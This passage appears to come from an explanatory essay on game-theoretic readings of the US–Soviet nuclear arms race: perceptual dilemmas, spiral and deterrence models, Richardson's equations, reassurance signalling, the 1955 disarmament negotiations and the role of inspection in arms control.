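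If each side misjudges the other, a cooperative first move should achieve more than it would in a prisoner's dilemma. Plous (1987) tested this experimentally in a second article, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*. Some subjects played a prisoner's dilemma and others a perceptual dilemma. They faced either Status Quo, a strategy that matched their own behaviour, or Disarmament Initiatives, which cooperated unconditionally for a time before it began to match.

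Matching alone kept behaviour, attitudes and emotions competitive in both games. The strategy that began with unconditional cooperation produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. This makes sense because a player who learns that the other will cooperate can exploit them in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a perceptual dilemma can reach the preferred outcome by cooperating too. The experiment supports starting with concessions if the superpowers were in a perceptual dilemma, but it doesn't show whether they were, because Plous chose the payoffs and his subjects were not governments.

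Plous argued the question again after the Soviet Union had collapsed, in *The Nuclear Arms Race: Prisoner's Dilemma or Perceptual Dilemma?* (1993). An Australian study had meanwhile put the question to outsiders, including federal parliamentarians, members of the Chamber of Commerce, and army and peace groups. The groups differed, but overall they saw a prisoner's dilemma between the superpowers more often than a perceptual one. Many respondents thought that both countries were aggressive and that nuclear war was not unlikely.

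The Australian result counts only partly against Plous. He expected each superpower to misjudge the other, and Australians watching both of them arm might have misjudged both in the same way. But the Australians may also have been right, since they had less reason to flatter either government than American senators had to think well of their own.

### What the surveys can establish

A politician risks nothing by telling a researcher that he favours mutual disarmament and that the other side wants superiority. Those answers make him look both peaceful and vigilant, so senators might have given them whatever they privately wanted. Governments had the same incentive when they made proposals. President Reagan's "zero option" offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, reports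 that Richard Perle, who devised the proposal, had trouble persuading Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger to support it. According to Perle, Weinberger wanted the American missiles in place and feared that Moscow would accept the offer. Other officials denied that the administration had meant the proposal to fail, but all of them connected the proposal with antinuclear feeling. If Perle remembered correctly, Weinberger at first preferred mutual arming to mutual restraint for these missiles, a deadlock preference that the offer of disarmament would not have revealed.

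One reply is that people do act out of fear when they have more at stake than their reputation. *War or Peace?* describes two behavioural experiments in which people made pre-emptive strikes against citizens of rival countries. The strikes were mainly defensive, even between groups with a history of mutual prejudice, such as Chinese and Japanese. Perceived competition seemed to make people expect aggression from the other side. These results make the stag hunt psychologically plausible, but the participants, unlike national leaders, faced no pressure from generals or arms manufacturers.

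Opinion about the Soviet Union was also less uniform than a simple perceptual dilemma implies. Jervis cites a survey from the 1970s in which 36 percent of American military officers considered Soviet motives primarily defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed only about whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand. If misperception was the main obstacle to arms control, agreements should have become easier to reach as more people came to see Soviet motives as defensive. Détente fits that expectation but doesn't prove that misperception was the main obstacle, since a government can also sign a treaty because it has begun to worry about the cost of an arms race.

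Senators did not decide how many missiles to build, and the president and the armed services may have ranked the outcomes differently. Plous's defenders can answer that the Senate still mattered, because it votes on military budgets and a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of its members. The Soviet half of the survey has no comparable defense, because people who stand in for a foreign elite can report only what they believe that elite wants, and the perceptual dilemma is a theory about errors in such beliefs. Soviet government records, which historians could begin to study after the Cold War, are a better test.

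Plous also asked about complete nuclear disarmament, which no negotiator could have delivered in 1985, while the actual talks concerned ceilings on particular weapons. An official might sincerely prefer a world without nuclear weapons to an American monopoly, and still prefer a lead of a thousand warheads to equal ceilings. The risks also differ, since fifty hidden weapons would be decisive after abolition but would change very little while both sides had thousands. A preference for disarmament is therefore weak evidence about R and T in the actual negotiations, though it does count against the idea that officials valued superiority in every form.

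The psychologist Morton Deutsch, who had studied the prisoner's dilemma in the laboratory, thought that each side was tempted to get ahead and also feared falling behind. American leaders believed that if the Soviet Union had developed the hydrogen bomb first, it would have tested the bomb and tried to exploit its lead, and Deutsch thought they were probably right. He and Plous agree that both sides were afraid, but they differ over what each would have done without that fear.

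### What each government would have had to want

The stag hunt reading requires that the officials who chose each side's forces were willing to forgo a lead in the weapon under discussion, even if they were sure the other side had stopped. In private, they should then have argued for building mainly because they feared being caught without the weapon, and argued less strongly when they had good evidence of the rival's restraint. An official who argues for going ahead because the other side has stopped, or is too far behind to respond, is ranking a lead (T) above mutual restraint (R).

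The stag hunt reading also has to explain why both sides kept building after they had forces able to survive an attack and retaliate. Such forces reduce what a state loses if its rival builds more. If S rises from 1 to 1.9, just below P, the threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.09, so a government that preferred restraint should have needed very little trust. The technology for a durable balance existed by the mid-1960s, but officials in both capitals did not accept that the balance would last, and both governments kept trying to escape it with new forces and strategies. If they did so because they feared losing the ability to retaliate, they believed S was still very low, and the stag hunt reading still fits. If they hoped to take that ability away from the other side, they preferred T to mutual restraint, and it does not fit.

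For the arms race to have been a stag hunt, both governments must have had these preferences at the same time. If only one did, it was right to fear its rival, and any reassurance from that rival would have been dishonest.

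## How could two defensive states drive each other to arm?

In a stag hunt, two governments that prefer restraint may still arm because they mistrust each other. In the spiral model, that mistrust can grow because each government's response seems to confirm the other's fears.

### From precaution to accusation

John Herz and the British historian Herbert Butterfield described the underlying problem separately around 1950. Butterfield argued that no leader can ever know what is in another leader's mind, as Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, point out. Jervis developed the idea into a model in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. Applied to two superpowers that want only safety, it runs as follows:

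1. Washington builds missiles so that it can retaliate if the Soviet Union attacks.
2. The same missiles could strike first, so the Soviet Union is less safe than before.
3. Moscow cannot be sure of American motives and builds missiles of its own.
4. Washington knows that its own motives are peaceful and assumes that Moscow knows it too. It therefore rules out fear as an explanation and concludes that Moscow is aggressive.
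5. Washington builds more missiles, and Moscow reasons about them in the same way.

Without the fourth step, Washington might see that it had frightened Moscow and look for ways to reassure it. Jervis adds that leaders who overlook the fear their weapons cause think the only drawback of weapons is their price, so when in doubt they build more.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* gives three possible reasons for the error. People tend to think circumstances forced them to act aggressively, and they expect others to see this. A nation's schoolbooks leave out the harm it has done to others, so its citizens interpret foreign complaints as malice. Governments also expect threats to make other states give in, but most states resist.

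Charles Glaser questioned whether rational governments would spiral at all. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), he argued that if peaceful and aggressive states would build the same missiles, building them should not change anyone's opinion of a state's motives. But the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that a rival does learn something from a buildup if it thinks the builder may already feel safe.

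For example, suppose Moscow sees a 50 percent chance that Washington is aggressive, and thinks a peaceful Washington is equally likely to feel safe or threatened. An aggressive government would always build missiles, but a peaceful one would build them only if it felt threatened. When Washington builds missiles, Moscow's estimate that Washington is aggressive rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 67 percent. If Washington is in fact peaceful and frightened, Moscow's estimate has become less accurate even though its reasoning was sound.

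### The opposite diagnosis

The deterrence model assumes the rival does want to expand. If a government makes a concession in the hope of better behaviour, the rival concludes that pressure works and demands more. When the government then threatens to resist, the rival does not believe the threat and may go far enough to start a war.

The two models therefore recommend opposite policies, because threats make a frightened rival more dangerous and concessions encourage an expansionist one. Jervis says that Britain's conciliation of Hitler was well designed to avoid needless conflict with a Germany satisfied with the status quo, but that it helped to destroy Europe.

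A rival's new missiles fit either model. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, observes that if behaviour alone could reveal a security dilemma, governments would recognise when they were in one. The MIT note suggests asking how the rival sees itself. A state that knows it is the aggressor will assume that others have guessed its aims, and will take a concession as weakness. One that believes it is the injured party may see firmness as an unprovoked attack. Firmness also matters more when the rival is strong or demands something, such as territory, that would help it take more.

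Sometimes neither policy works. In what Jervis calls a "deep" security dilemma, both governments would give up expansion in return for safety, but they cannot both be safe. If each feels secure only when its army is larger than the other's, conciliation fails, just as it would with an aggressor.

### When reactions fade and when they grow

How far a spiral goes depends partly on the offence–defence balance, meaning whether it is easier to attack or to defend. Jervis separates two questions about this balance. The first, which mainly affects arms races, is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. The second, which affects crises, is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces that already exist.

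If it costs 60 cents to offset each dollar the other side spends, each response is smaller than the last. An American increase of $100 million leads to a Soviet increase of $60 million, then an American one of $36 million, and the two sides' increases together never exceed $250 million. If it costs $1.10, each response is larger than the last.

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson had put this kind of interaction into two equations. Let x be the level of American arms and y the level of Soviet arms. The rates at which they change are:

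dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The terms ky and lx represent fear, since each side adds arms in proportion to what the other has. The terms ax and by represent the burden of arms already held, which slows further building. The constants g and h stand for grievances, which lead a state to arm even against an unarmed rival.

Suppose both sides start with no arms and adjust once a year, with a and b at 0.4 and g and h at 10. The table shows the level each side reaches.

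| Year | Weaker fear (k = l = 0.2) | Stronger fear (k = l = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 21 |
| 5 | 34 | 61 |
| 10 | 45 | 159 |
| 20 | 49 | 573 |

Arms settle at 50 with weaker fear but grow without limit with stronger fear. In general, they settle if a × b is greater than k × l. Here a × b is 0.16, while k × l is 0.04 with weaker fear and 0.25 with stronger fear. When fear is that strong, even two governments without grievances will race once either has any weapons.

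These equations treat arming as an automatic reaction. In them, Washington reacts to a hundred Soviet missiles in the same way whether or not those missiles threaten its own, and neither government can foresee the race and offer to stop. Richardson described the equations as an account of what people would do if they did not stop to think. Jervis finds that they fit the years before 1914 well, when governments expected short, decisive wars and raised their military budgets sharply in response to their rivals. But because the equations leave out what governments want, a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt could produce the same arms buildup.

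A similar feedback can arise between governments that choose how much to arm. In the model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018), arming to deter an attack makes the status quo less valuable to the government that arms. War becomes more attractive to that government, so the other side needs more arms to deter it. This can happen even when neither government is uncertain about the other's aims.

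### Telling offence from defence

Jervis's other variable is whether the forces that protect a state can also be used to attack. A state can defend itself with either fixed forts or tanks, but of the two it can only invade with tanks. When defensive forces differ from offensive ones, a peaceful state can buy the defensive kind, and other states can recognise it as peaceful. This signal is imperfect because an aggressor may also want protection. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of central Europe would rethink their foreign policies because France could no longer come to their aid.

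Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". Neither superpower could protect its cities, so each relied on its ability to destroy the other's in retaliation. Weapons suited only to retaliation help preserve the peace, while anything that would spare a country from retaliation makes it easier for that country to attack. By this reasoning, an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around cities is offensive. Some arms control supporters who opposed such systems accepted ABM sites around missile fields, which would protect the means of retaliation.

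Putting several independently targeted warheads on each missile (MIRV) favours the attacker. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires its whole force destroys 500 missiles and leaves the victim with 500. If every missile carries three, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 with 667 missiles and keep 333.

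Missiles on submarines came closest to being purely defensive. When Jervis wrote in 1978, they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets. They were also not the main weapon against other missile submarines, which an attacker would first have to find with anti-submarine forces. One side could therefore add missile submarines without endangering the other's, and could show restraint by not developing anti-submarine forces. But the US Navy also wanted those forces to protect Atlantic shipping in a long war. Jervis thought it might be worth giving up some of that protection to reassure Moscow.

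Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds, for which Jervis suggested these nuclear examples:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Most dangerous: both sides rely on land-based missiles with MIRV | Milder security dilemma: both rely on well-protected land-based missiles without MIRV |
| **Offensive and defensive forces differ** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible: both rely on submarines that the other can find | Safest: both rely on submarines that the other cannot find |

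A working defence of cities could stop retaliating missiles, so it would take two countries out of the safest world even if their submarines stayed hidden. Officials also have a reason to match the other side's submarine missiles if they think they could win a limited nuclear war, or that allies judge resolve by counting warheads.

Later writers have questioned how much safety the favourable conditions provide. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery, 2006) argues that a strong defensive advantage makes it harder to show peaceful aims, because every state then buys defensive weapons and only a large concession stands out. Montgomery thinks states can reveal their motives safely only when offence and defence differ and neither has the advantage. *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (Rosato, 2026) goes further, arguing that great powers are always in a security dilemma and that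 it almost invariably makes them compete. If Rosato is right, the shift to submarines could have made war less likely without ending the arms race.

### Reassurance as a test

Talking may not stop a spiral. Acharya and Ramsay model two countries that each receive a slightly unreliable reading of whether offence has the advantage, which determines whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. A country whose reading only just indicates a stag hunt worries that the other's indicates a prisoner's dilemma, so it arms. A country with a slightly better reading expects this and arms too, and the same reasoning applies to every better reading. In their simplest example, this happens whenever the trust threshold is above 0.5. Both countries then arm even when each is certain they are in a stag hunt, and in many versions of the model diplomatic messages make no difference.

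Kydd's model, in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, deals with doubt about motives and lets governments prove themselves by taking risks. Each government knows whether it has stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma preferences, but not which the other has. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, use these payoffs, which are the ranks from the earlier tables minus 2:

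| | R | T | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful government (stag hunt) | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Exploitative government (prisoner's dilemma) | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The two governments play twice, and the first-round payoffs are multiplied by α, which measures the stakes in that round. The level of trust, t, is the probability that the other government is peaceful. Reassurance works if peaceful governments refrain from arming in the first round and exploitative ones arm, because each side then learns whether the other is peaceful. A peaceful government then refrains in the second round only if the other refrained in the first.

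If a peaceful government refrains in the first round, it expects t(2α + 2) − (1 − t)α over the two rounds. If it arms, it expects tα, because it has lost the other's trust. When t is below 0.5, refraining is worth the risk if:

α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t)

An exploitative government that arms at once expects 2tα. If it refrains in order to cheat later, it expects t(α + 2) − (1 − t)α. Arming at once is better if:

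α ≥ 2t

With trust at one in three, the first round therefore separates the two types if α is between 0.67 and 2. At lower stakes an exploitative government can pretend to be peaceful, while at higher stakes even a peaceful one is too afraid to refrain from arming. A suitable value of α exists however low trust is, so Kydd concludes that peaceful states can always find a way to reassure each other. But with trust at one in ten, the range shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.25, and a real government would have trouble designing a concession that precisely.

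Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people at Purdue University, almost all of them undergraduates. They paired the subjects at random, gave each one peaceful or exploitative payoffs, and told them that their partner had a one-third, one-half or two-thirds chance of being peaceful. The second round paid up to $1, and α varied from 0.2 to 2. Between rounds, the subjects saw what their partner had done and guessed whether the partner was peaceful or exploitative.

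The mechanism worked in the direction Kydd predicted. When α, the measure of first-round stakes, was 0.2, fewer than 60 percent of those who cooperated in the first round were peaceful, but when it was 2, nearly 85 percent were. Pairs of peaceful players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But even at the best value of α, only just over 40 percent of these pairs did, although the model predicted that all of them would in most of the conditions tested. The share peaked at 54 percent when trust was highest, and was only 20 to 40 percent even at intermediate stakes when trust was lowest.

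Excessive pessimism explains part of the gap. At the highest level of trust and an α of 0.6, peaceful players could expect $0.91 if they cooperated first and $0.65 if they did not, yet many refused. Where cooperating was the better choice, the peaceful players who refused guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated. Officials may reason better than students about such choices, but their task is harder because nobody tells them the probability that their rival is peaceful.

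### Small steps without a treaty

The American psychologist Charles Osgood had already proposed a practical method, graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT), in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A government announces a series of conciliatory steps, explains their purpose and carries them out on schedule, whether or not its rival has promised anything in return. It chooses steps that the rival can verify and invites the rival to respond in kind. If the rival does, the government takes larger steps. If the rival takes advantage, the government resists just enough to restore the earlier position. It keeps the ability to retaliate throughout, so that no single step can lead to disaster.

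GRIT addresses a weakness of tit-for-tat. Two governments that are arming and copying each other will go on arming, because neither makes the first conciliatory move. Plous's experiment with unconditional first moves supports Osgood on this point. Kydd's model also gives a reason to begin with small steps when trust is low, so that little is at stake.

However, Osgood's safety rule limits how much a first step can show about a country's intentions. An exploitative government could also take a step that barely affects its security, so the rival may dismiss it as propaganda. The steps have to continue until a government that was only pretending would have to give up a lot to keep going. Kennedy's steps towards Moscow in 1963 and Gorbachev's concessions in the 1980s are the usual examples of GRIT in practice.

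### Was the United States reacting at all?

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter challenged the idea that exaggerated fears had driven the American buildup. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he compared 51 forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber forces, made by American defence secretaries in the 1960s, with what the Soviet Union later deployed. Soviet forces exceeded the middle of the predicted range in 49 cases and the top in 42. Adjusted for inflation, American spending on strategic forces had fallen by about two-thirds since around 1960. If the United States had been caught in a spiral, it would probably have overestimated Soviet forces and spent more.

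Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed that the term "arms race" misled as much as it informed, but granted that each country watched the other's programmes almost desperately. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) later used both men's work to dispute the claim that new American weapons are unnecessary and provoke rivals into arming.

Wohlstetter's critics can point to other years and other weapons. The New York Review of Books published the opposite claim, that government experts had usually overestimated the danger, citing mainly a false alarm about vast Soviet ABM systems that lasted from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. Pavel Podvig found in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that the United States seriously overestimated the capabilities of Soviet land-based missiles in the 1970s. Some intelligence projections gave the Soviet Union as many as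 14,000 warheads on these missiles by the mid-1980s. When those projections were made, it was adding about 500 a year, or only 5,000 over a decade.

These findings are compatible, since officials could undercount missiles in one decade and overrate their capabilities in the next. Spending is also a poor guide to how threatening a force looks. By the mid-1970s, the United States had about 2,200 warheads on its land-based missiles, more than two for each of the 1,054 silos the Interim Agreement allowed it. That gave Moscow reason to worry regardless of the Pentagon's budget.

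Wohlstetter's figures are stronger evidence against mechanical accounts such as Richardson's, in which one side's arms rise with the other's, than against the spiral model, which concerns how governments interpret each other's motives. Low forecasts could even have increased suspicion, because officials who had expected Moscow to stop at equality would have had to explain why it kept building.

A spiral is thus a change in beliefs, and it can occur in more than one game. In a stag hunt, each time a government infers that the other is hostile, it becomes less confident of the other's restraint, until its confidence falls below the trust threshold. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same inference persuades a government that its rival will not reciprocate, so an arrangement that both could have kept breaks down. Beliefs can also change the game. Glaser notes that a state that wants only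 security may come to see expansion as useful once it thinks its rival is greedy, which gives it the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma. Proof that Washington and Moscow misread each other would therefore not settle whether either would have accepted equal limits if it had understood the other correctly.

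## Did the superpowers want limits at all, and how could anyone tell?

According to the deadlock reading, at least one superpower preferred the arms race to equal limits. American critics of arms control have usually attributed this preference to Moscow. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) mocks the assumption that opponents with hostile aims will limit the weapons those aims depend on. But some of the best evidence of deadlock comes from the 1955 negotiations, in which the United States was the reluctant side.

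### The Soviet offer of May 1955

For years Moscow had demanded a ban on nuclear weapons, whatever happened to conventional forces. In September 1954 it agreed to negotiate on an Anglo-French plan that would phase in nuclear and conventional disarmament together. On 10 May 1955 it accepted Western ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million troops each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. The nuclear ban would take effect only after most of the troop cuts, and international inspectors would staff control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields.

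In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista (1990) concluded from declassified American papers that the United States had not wanted an agreement at the time, which made the game a deadlock. By his account, the two sides were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty before the talks failed, so the public record looks like a prisoner's dilemma, in which both governments wanted a treaty but could not trust each other to keep it.

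American officials had been debating this in private for some time. In June 1954, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) told Defense Secretary Charles Wilson that any agreement they could expect from Moscow would seriously harm American security. They wanted to stop negotiating until the Soviet Union showed a basic change of attitude, for instance by freeing Eastern Europe, removing the Iron Curtain or agreeing to fair peace treaties with Germany and Austria. They also wanted the West to press its demands while the United States still had atomic superiority, which they expected it to lose by about 1959.

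The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State* (1955) records a January 1955 discussion in which one official said the Pentagon's position was that no disarmament would serve American security for the foreseeable future. Another asked whether the group accepted a Pentagon idea to design a plan as unacceptable to Moscow as possible. Wilson rejected the idea and said he wanted a fair plan that both governments could accept. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles doubted that any plan would work with a power the United States did not trust, but he thought the United States had to keep trying because the world would otherwise conclude that it wanted to keep its nuclear superiority.

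Sixteen days after the Soviet offer, Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, recommended that the United States stop proposing to eliminate nuclear weapons. Eisenhower largely agreed that a ban offered little hope of removing the danger, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). At the Geneva summit on 21 July, he proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would let the other photograph its territory from the air. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) treats this as a failed attempt at cooperation. But Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) says Dulles supported it to divert public and allied pressure for arms control. In September, Stassen placed a reservation on all the positions the United States had taken before the summit.

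On 30 December, Stassen told Dulles over dinner that his group now believed substantial disarmament would not be in the American interest. Dulles replied, according to his *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1955), that they could not go on much longer "pretending that we were for reduction of armament".

Fear of cheating complicates Evangelista's conclusion. The Joint Chiefs expected Moscow to break any treaty it signed, so they thought a treaty that promised mutual restraint (R) would lead to the United States restraining itself while Moscow kept arming (S). A government with stag hunt preferences would also refuse such a treaty. The game was a deadlock only if officials would have refused limits even when they expected Moscow to observe them.

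Some of the objections applied even to a treaty that both sides kept. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Anderson argued in January that American industry was ready to expand arms production quickly, and that the United States would lose this readiness if it disarmed honestly, while a totalitarian state could rearm faster. Stassen made a similar point in December. By this reasoning, the United States would be weaker when the treaty ended. But Stassen's group wanted to stabilise forces at about their existing level, which would have preserved the American lead. The evidence for deadlock is therefore good on deep cuts but much weaker on a freeze.

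Moscow also met part of one of the Joint Chiefs' conditions when it signed the treaty restoring Austria's independence, five days after making its offer. The Joint Chiefs and Dulles were still resisting Stassen's proposals the following January, according to *The Illusion of Progress, 1956*. This suggests that a single substantial concession did little to change the Joint Chiefs' view, but they had asked for much more than Austria, and meeting more of their conditions might have satisfied them.

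### Who preferred the race?

Evangelista thinks that Eisenhower and Dulles regarded the arms race as costly, but that the Joint Chiefs, whose institutions benefited from it, did not and could veto concessions. Fearon replies that the Joint Chiefs had no formal power to stop a president, though their testimony to Congress could sometimes have that effect. If Evangelista is right, neither of the usual strategies for encouraging cooperation would have worked, because neither changes what a military service gains from new weapons. Tit-for-tat treats a government as one player who responds to rewards, and Osgood's graduated concessions are meant to correct mistaken fears. A foreign concession can still help if it strengthens the officials who want an agreement, which is why Evangelista stresses the connection between coalitions at home and bargaining abroad.

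Soviet supporters of arms control faced domestic opponents too. They often had to argue that the Soviet Union was strong enough to negotiate, because arguing from weakness would have hurt their case. Evangelista notes that some Western analysts took these arguments at face value and thought Moscow was confident, at a time when the United States was far ahead.

Domestic politics can also lead to a treaty. In her study of arms control, Vaynman argues that a change of leader or social unrest makes a rival's future conduct less certain. Governments that had relied on informal understandings may then protect themselves with a lightly monitored agreement, while those that had expected the rival to cheat may risk an agreement with intensive inspection.

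Downs and colleagues rank the outcomes for each government separately and then combine the rankings into a game, which allows the two governments to have different preferences. Reciprocity, whether tacit or negotiated, can restrain a government with prisoner's dilemma preferences. A government with stag hunt preferences may stop arming after a unilateral step makes it feel safer. Downs and colleagues cite the British foreign minister Lord Palmerston, who thought France should see the removal of Belgian fortresses near its border as proof of other countries' peaceful intentions. If a government has deadlock preferences, the other side has to make arming less attractive to it or offer it something it wants on another issue.

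Making arms less attractive can lead a rival to build more of them. Suppose a new defence makes each of the rival's missiles 10 percent less effective. The rival then needs about 10 percent more missiles, at 10 percent more cost, to do the same damage. If it settles for 5 percent less destructive power, it will still build about 4 percent more missiles than before, but if it settles for 15 percent less, it will build about 6 percent fewer. Downs and colleagues conclude that one can't predict which will happen without knowing how sensitive the rival is to cost.

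### Why behaviour is poor evidence

The same buildup can come from a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a deadlock, so an analyst can't tell from the buildup alone which one produced it. To compare T with R, the analyst needs a case in which a government knew that its rival had stopped. To compare R with P, the analyst needs a case in which a government could have had an equal limit that it expected both sides to keep. Such cases are rare, and the evidence about them may stay secret for decades. Evangelista reports that he did not obtain the full text of Wilson's June 1955 memorandum until 1989, after Reagan administration officials had refused in 1982 to declassify much of it.

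A signed treaty doesn't settle the question either. Two governments can easily agree to ban a weapon that neither wants to build, and both will comply because they have no reason to cheat. Fearon cites an argument by Downs, Rocke and Peter Barsoom that US–Soviet agreements did not greatly alter either side's arms policies, and that states choose only limits they expect to be able to enforce.

Governments also sign treaties for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three purposes, disarmament, stability and advantage, and finds all of them in the Nixon administration's negotiation of the ABM Treaty. A government that wants an advantage may agree to limit the weapons in which its rival is ahead, even if it has no interest in ending the race as a whole.

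Other critics object to the games themselves. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. He wanted models in which each player can make its choice depend on the other's. Downs and colleagues thought this removed the problem by definition. They suggested that if governments can respond to each other within a week, an analyst should treat the arms race as a game played every week.

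However, the result can depend on the length of a round, which is the time it takes to detect and respond to the other side's move. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, restraint requires a government to value the next round at least half as much as the present one. A government that values next year at only a tenth of this year will not show restraint if rounds last a year. If rounds last a week, it values the next one at 0.1^(1/52), or about 96 percent of the present one, so restraint is possible even though its preferences haven't changed.

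Jervis (1988), in *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation*, objected that theorists took preferences as given without asking how governments form them or how often a prisoner's dilemma occurs. He also found "cooperation" and "defection" hard to define. He cites 1986 newspaper reports on the unratified SALT II treaty. In August, an Air Force delay was reportedly keeping the United States within the treaty's limits. In November the country exceeded them, and some critics thought the administration did so partly to show that the scandal over its arms sales to Iran had not weakened it. An analyst who recorded only cooperation followed by defection would miss these explanations, and neither concerns the value of mutual restraint.

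### Willing governments may still disagree about terms

Fearon questions modeling each issue as a single game. Almost any arms treaty could take many forms, so governments first have to agree on its terms. They then face the problem of enforcing it, which resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

In his model, two states both prefer either of two treaties to none, but disagree about which is better. The first state's share of the benefits is x under one treaty and y, which is smaller, under the other. The second state gets the rest. Each waits for the other to give in, at costs of c₁ and c₂ a year, and discounts the future at a yearly rate of r. If neither gives in at once, the average wait for an agreement is:

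(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

If x is 1, y is 0, both costs of waiting are 5 and r is 10 percent, the wait averages one year. If r falls to 2 percent, it averages five years. If both costs also fall to 1, it averages 25 years.

Patience therefore makes a treaty easier to enforce, as in Axelrod's account, but harder to reach, because better terms are worth waiting for if they will last. Fearon acknowledges that his model allows only two possible treaties. If the states could offer any compromise and knew each other's preferences, in most models they would agree immediately. If they could offer any compromise but were unsure how much the other would accept, long delays could still occur.

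Fearon applies this to 1955. Dulles wrote in June that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power it "should not" give up "cheaply". Fearon takes this as evidence that Dulles thought the race was costly but expected Moscow to give in first. At the council meeting in May, Eisenhower worried that if the Russians learned of the American plans, they would treat them as a starting point for bargaining and demand more.

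This describes Dulles better than pure deadlock does, since he saw the race as a burden and hoped for something in return. It fits the Joint Chiefs less well. If a government would sign only after its rival had given up Eastern Europe, waiting for better terms is almost the same as refusing a treaty. If Moscow had improved its offer, a government that was holding out should at some point have accepted, while one in deadlock should have found new objections or withdrawn its earlier proposals. The American reservation of September 1955 is evidence for deadlock, at least on the terms then available.

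Historians who study negotiations may also underestimate the fear of cheating. Governments that expect to be unable to enforce any treaty have little reason to negotiate seriously, so detailed records will come mainly from talks in which enforcement looked manageable and the remaining disputes were about terms.

### When inspection is itself a threat

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, raise a problem for the deadlock reading. Arming is expensive, so even officials who believe in superiority should prefer to get it by treaty. Two governments that expect a race to end with one ahead by three to two could agree on that ratio and save the money. Their refusal to accept equal limits therefore doesn't explain why they fail to agree on any limits. The argument is weaker if the governments disagree about who would win, or if the officials who decide don't regard military spending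 as a cost.

Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that inspectors see too much. In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other wants to be sure that it does not. The first can admit inspectors or rely on the other to watch from outside. In each period, a secret programme costs k and succeeds with probability λ, bringing a gain of G. Monitoring catches an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ. If V is the value of avoiding an arms race or war, and periods are short enough to ignore discounting, a treaty can deter cheating when:

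[λ + τ(1 − λ)]V ≥ λG − k

The left side is what a cheating state can expect to lose, because the other state will end the arrangement if it catches the programme or if the new weapons appear. The right side is what the cheating state can expect to gain. With λ at 0.1, V at 5, k at 1 and G at 50, τ must be at least 78 percent, but 33 percent is enough if G is 30. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons therefore needs less monitoring than a complete ban, under which a few hidden weapons would matter far more.

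If inspections revealed only violations, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With good enough inspections, a state that signed would be no worse prepared if its rival armed than a state that had not signed, and both would save the cost of the race until that happened. But inspectors may also learn where to aim missiles or which defences are weak. Above a certain level of access, the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the treaty.

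Suppose a 78 percent chance of detection is needed to deter cheating, but inspections that give more than a 60 percent chance would reveal enough other secrets to make an attack or a new buildup worthwhile for the inspecting state. No level of inspection then satisfies both governments, so they will arm even though both would prefer a treaty. If they can protect their other secrets well enough to raise the safe level to 85 percent, inspections with a detection chance between 78 and 85 percent would make a treaty possible.

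Officials on both sides recognised the problem. Coe and Vaynman cite a 1951 CIA report that concluded that more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but increase the risk of exposing American secrets. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that inspectors could no more resist spying than a mouse could resist a piece of cheese.

The theory also explains some agreements outside the Cold War. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They did not limit armies or air forces, because limits on those would have required inspection. Britain opposed inspection partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and it feared that France would stop believing its promise of protection if inspectors found the shortage.

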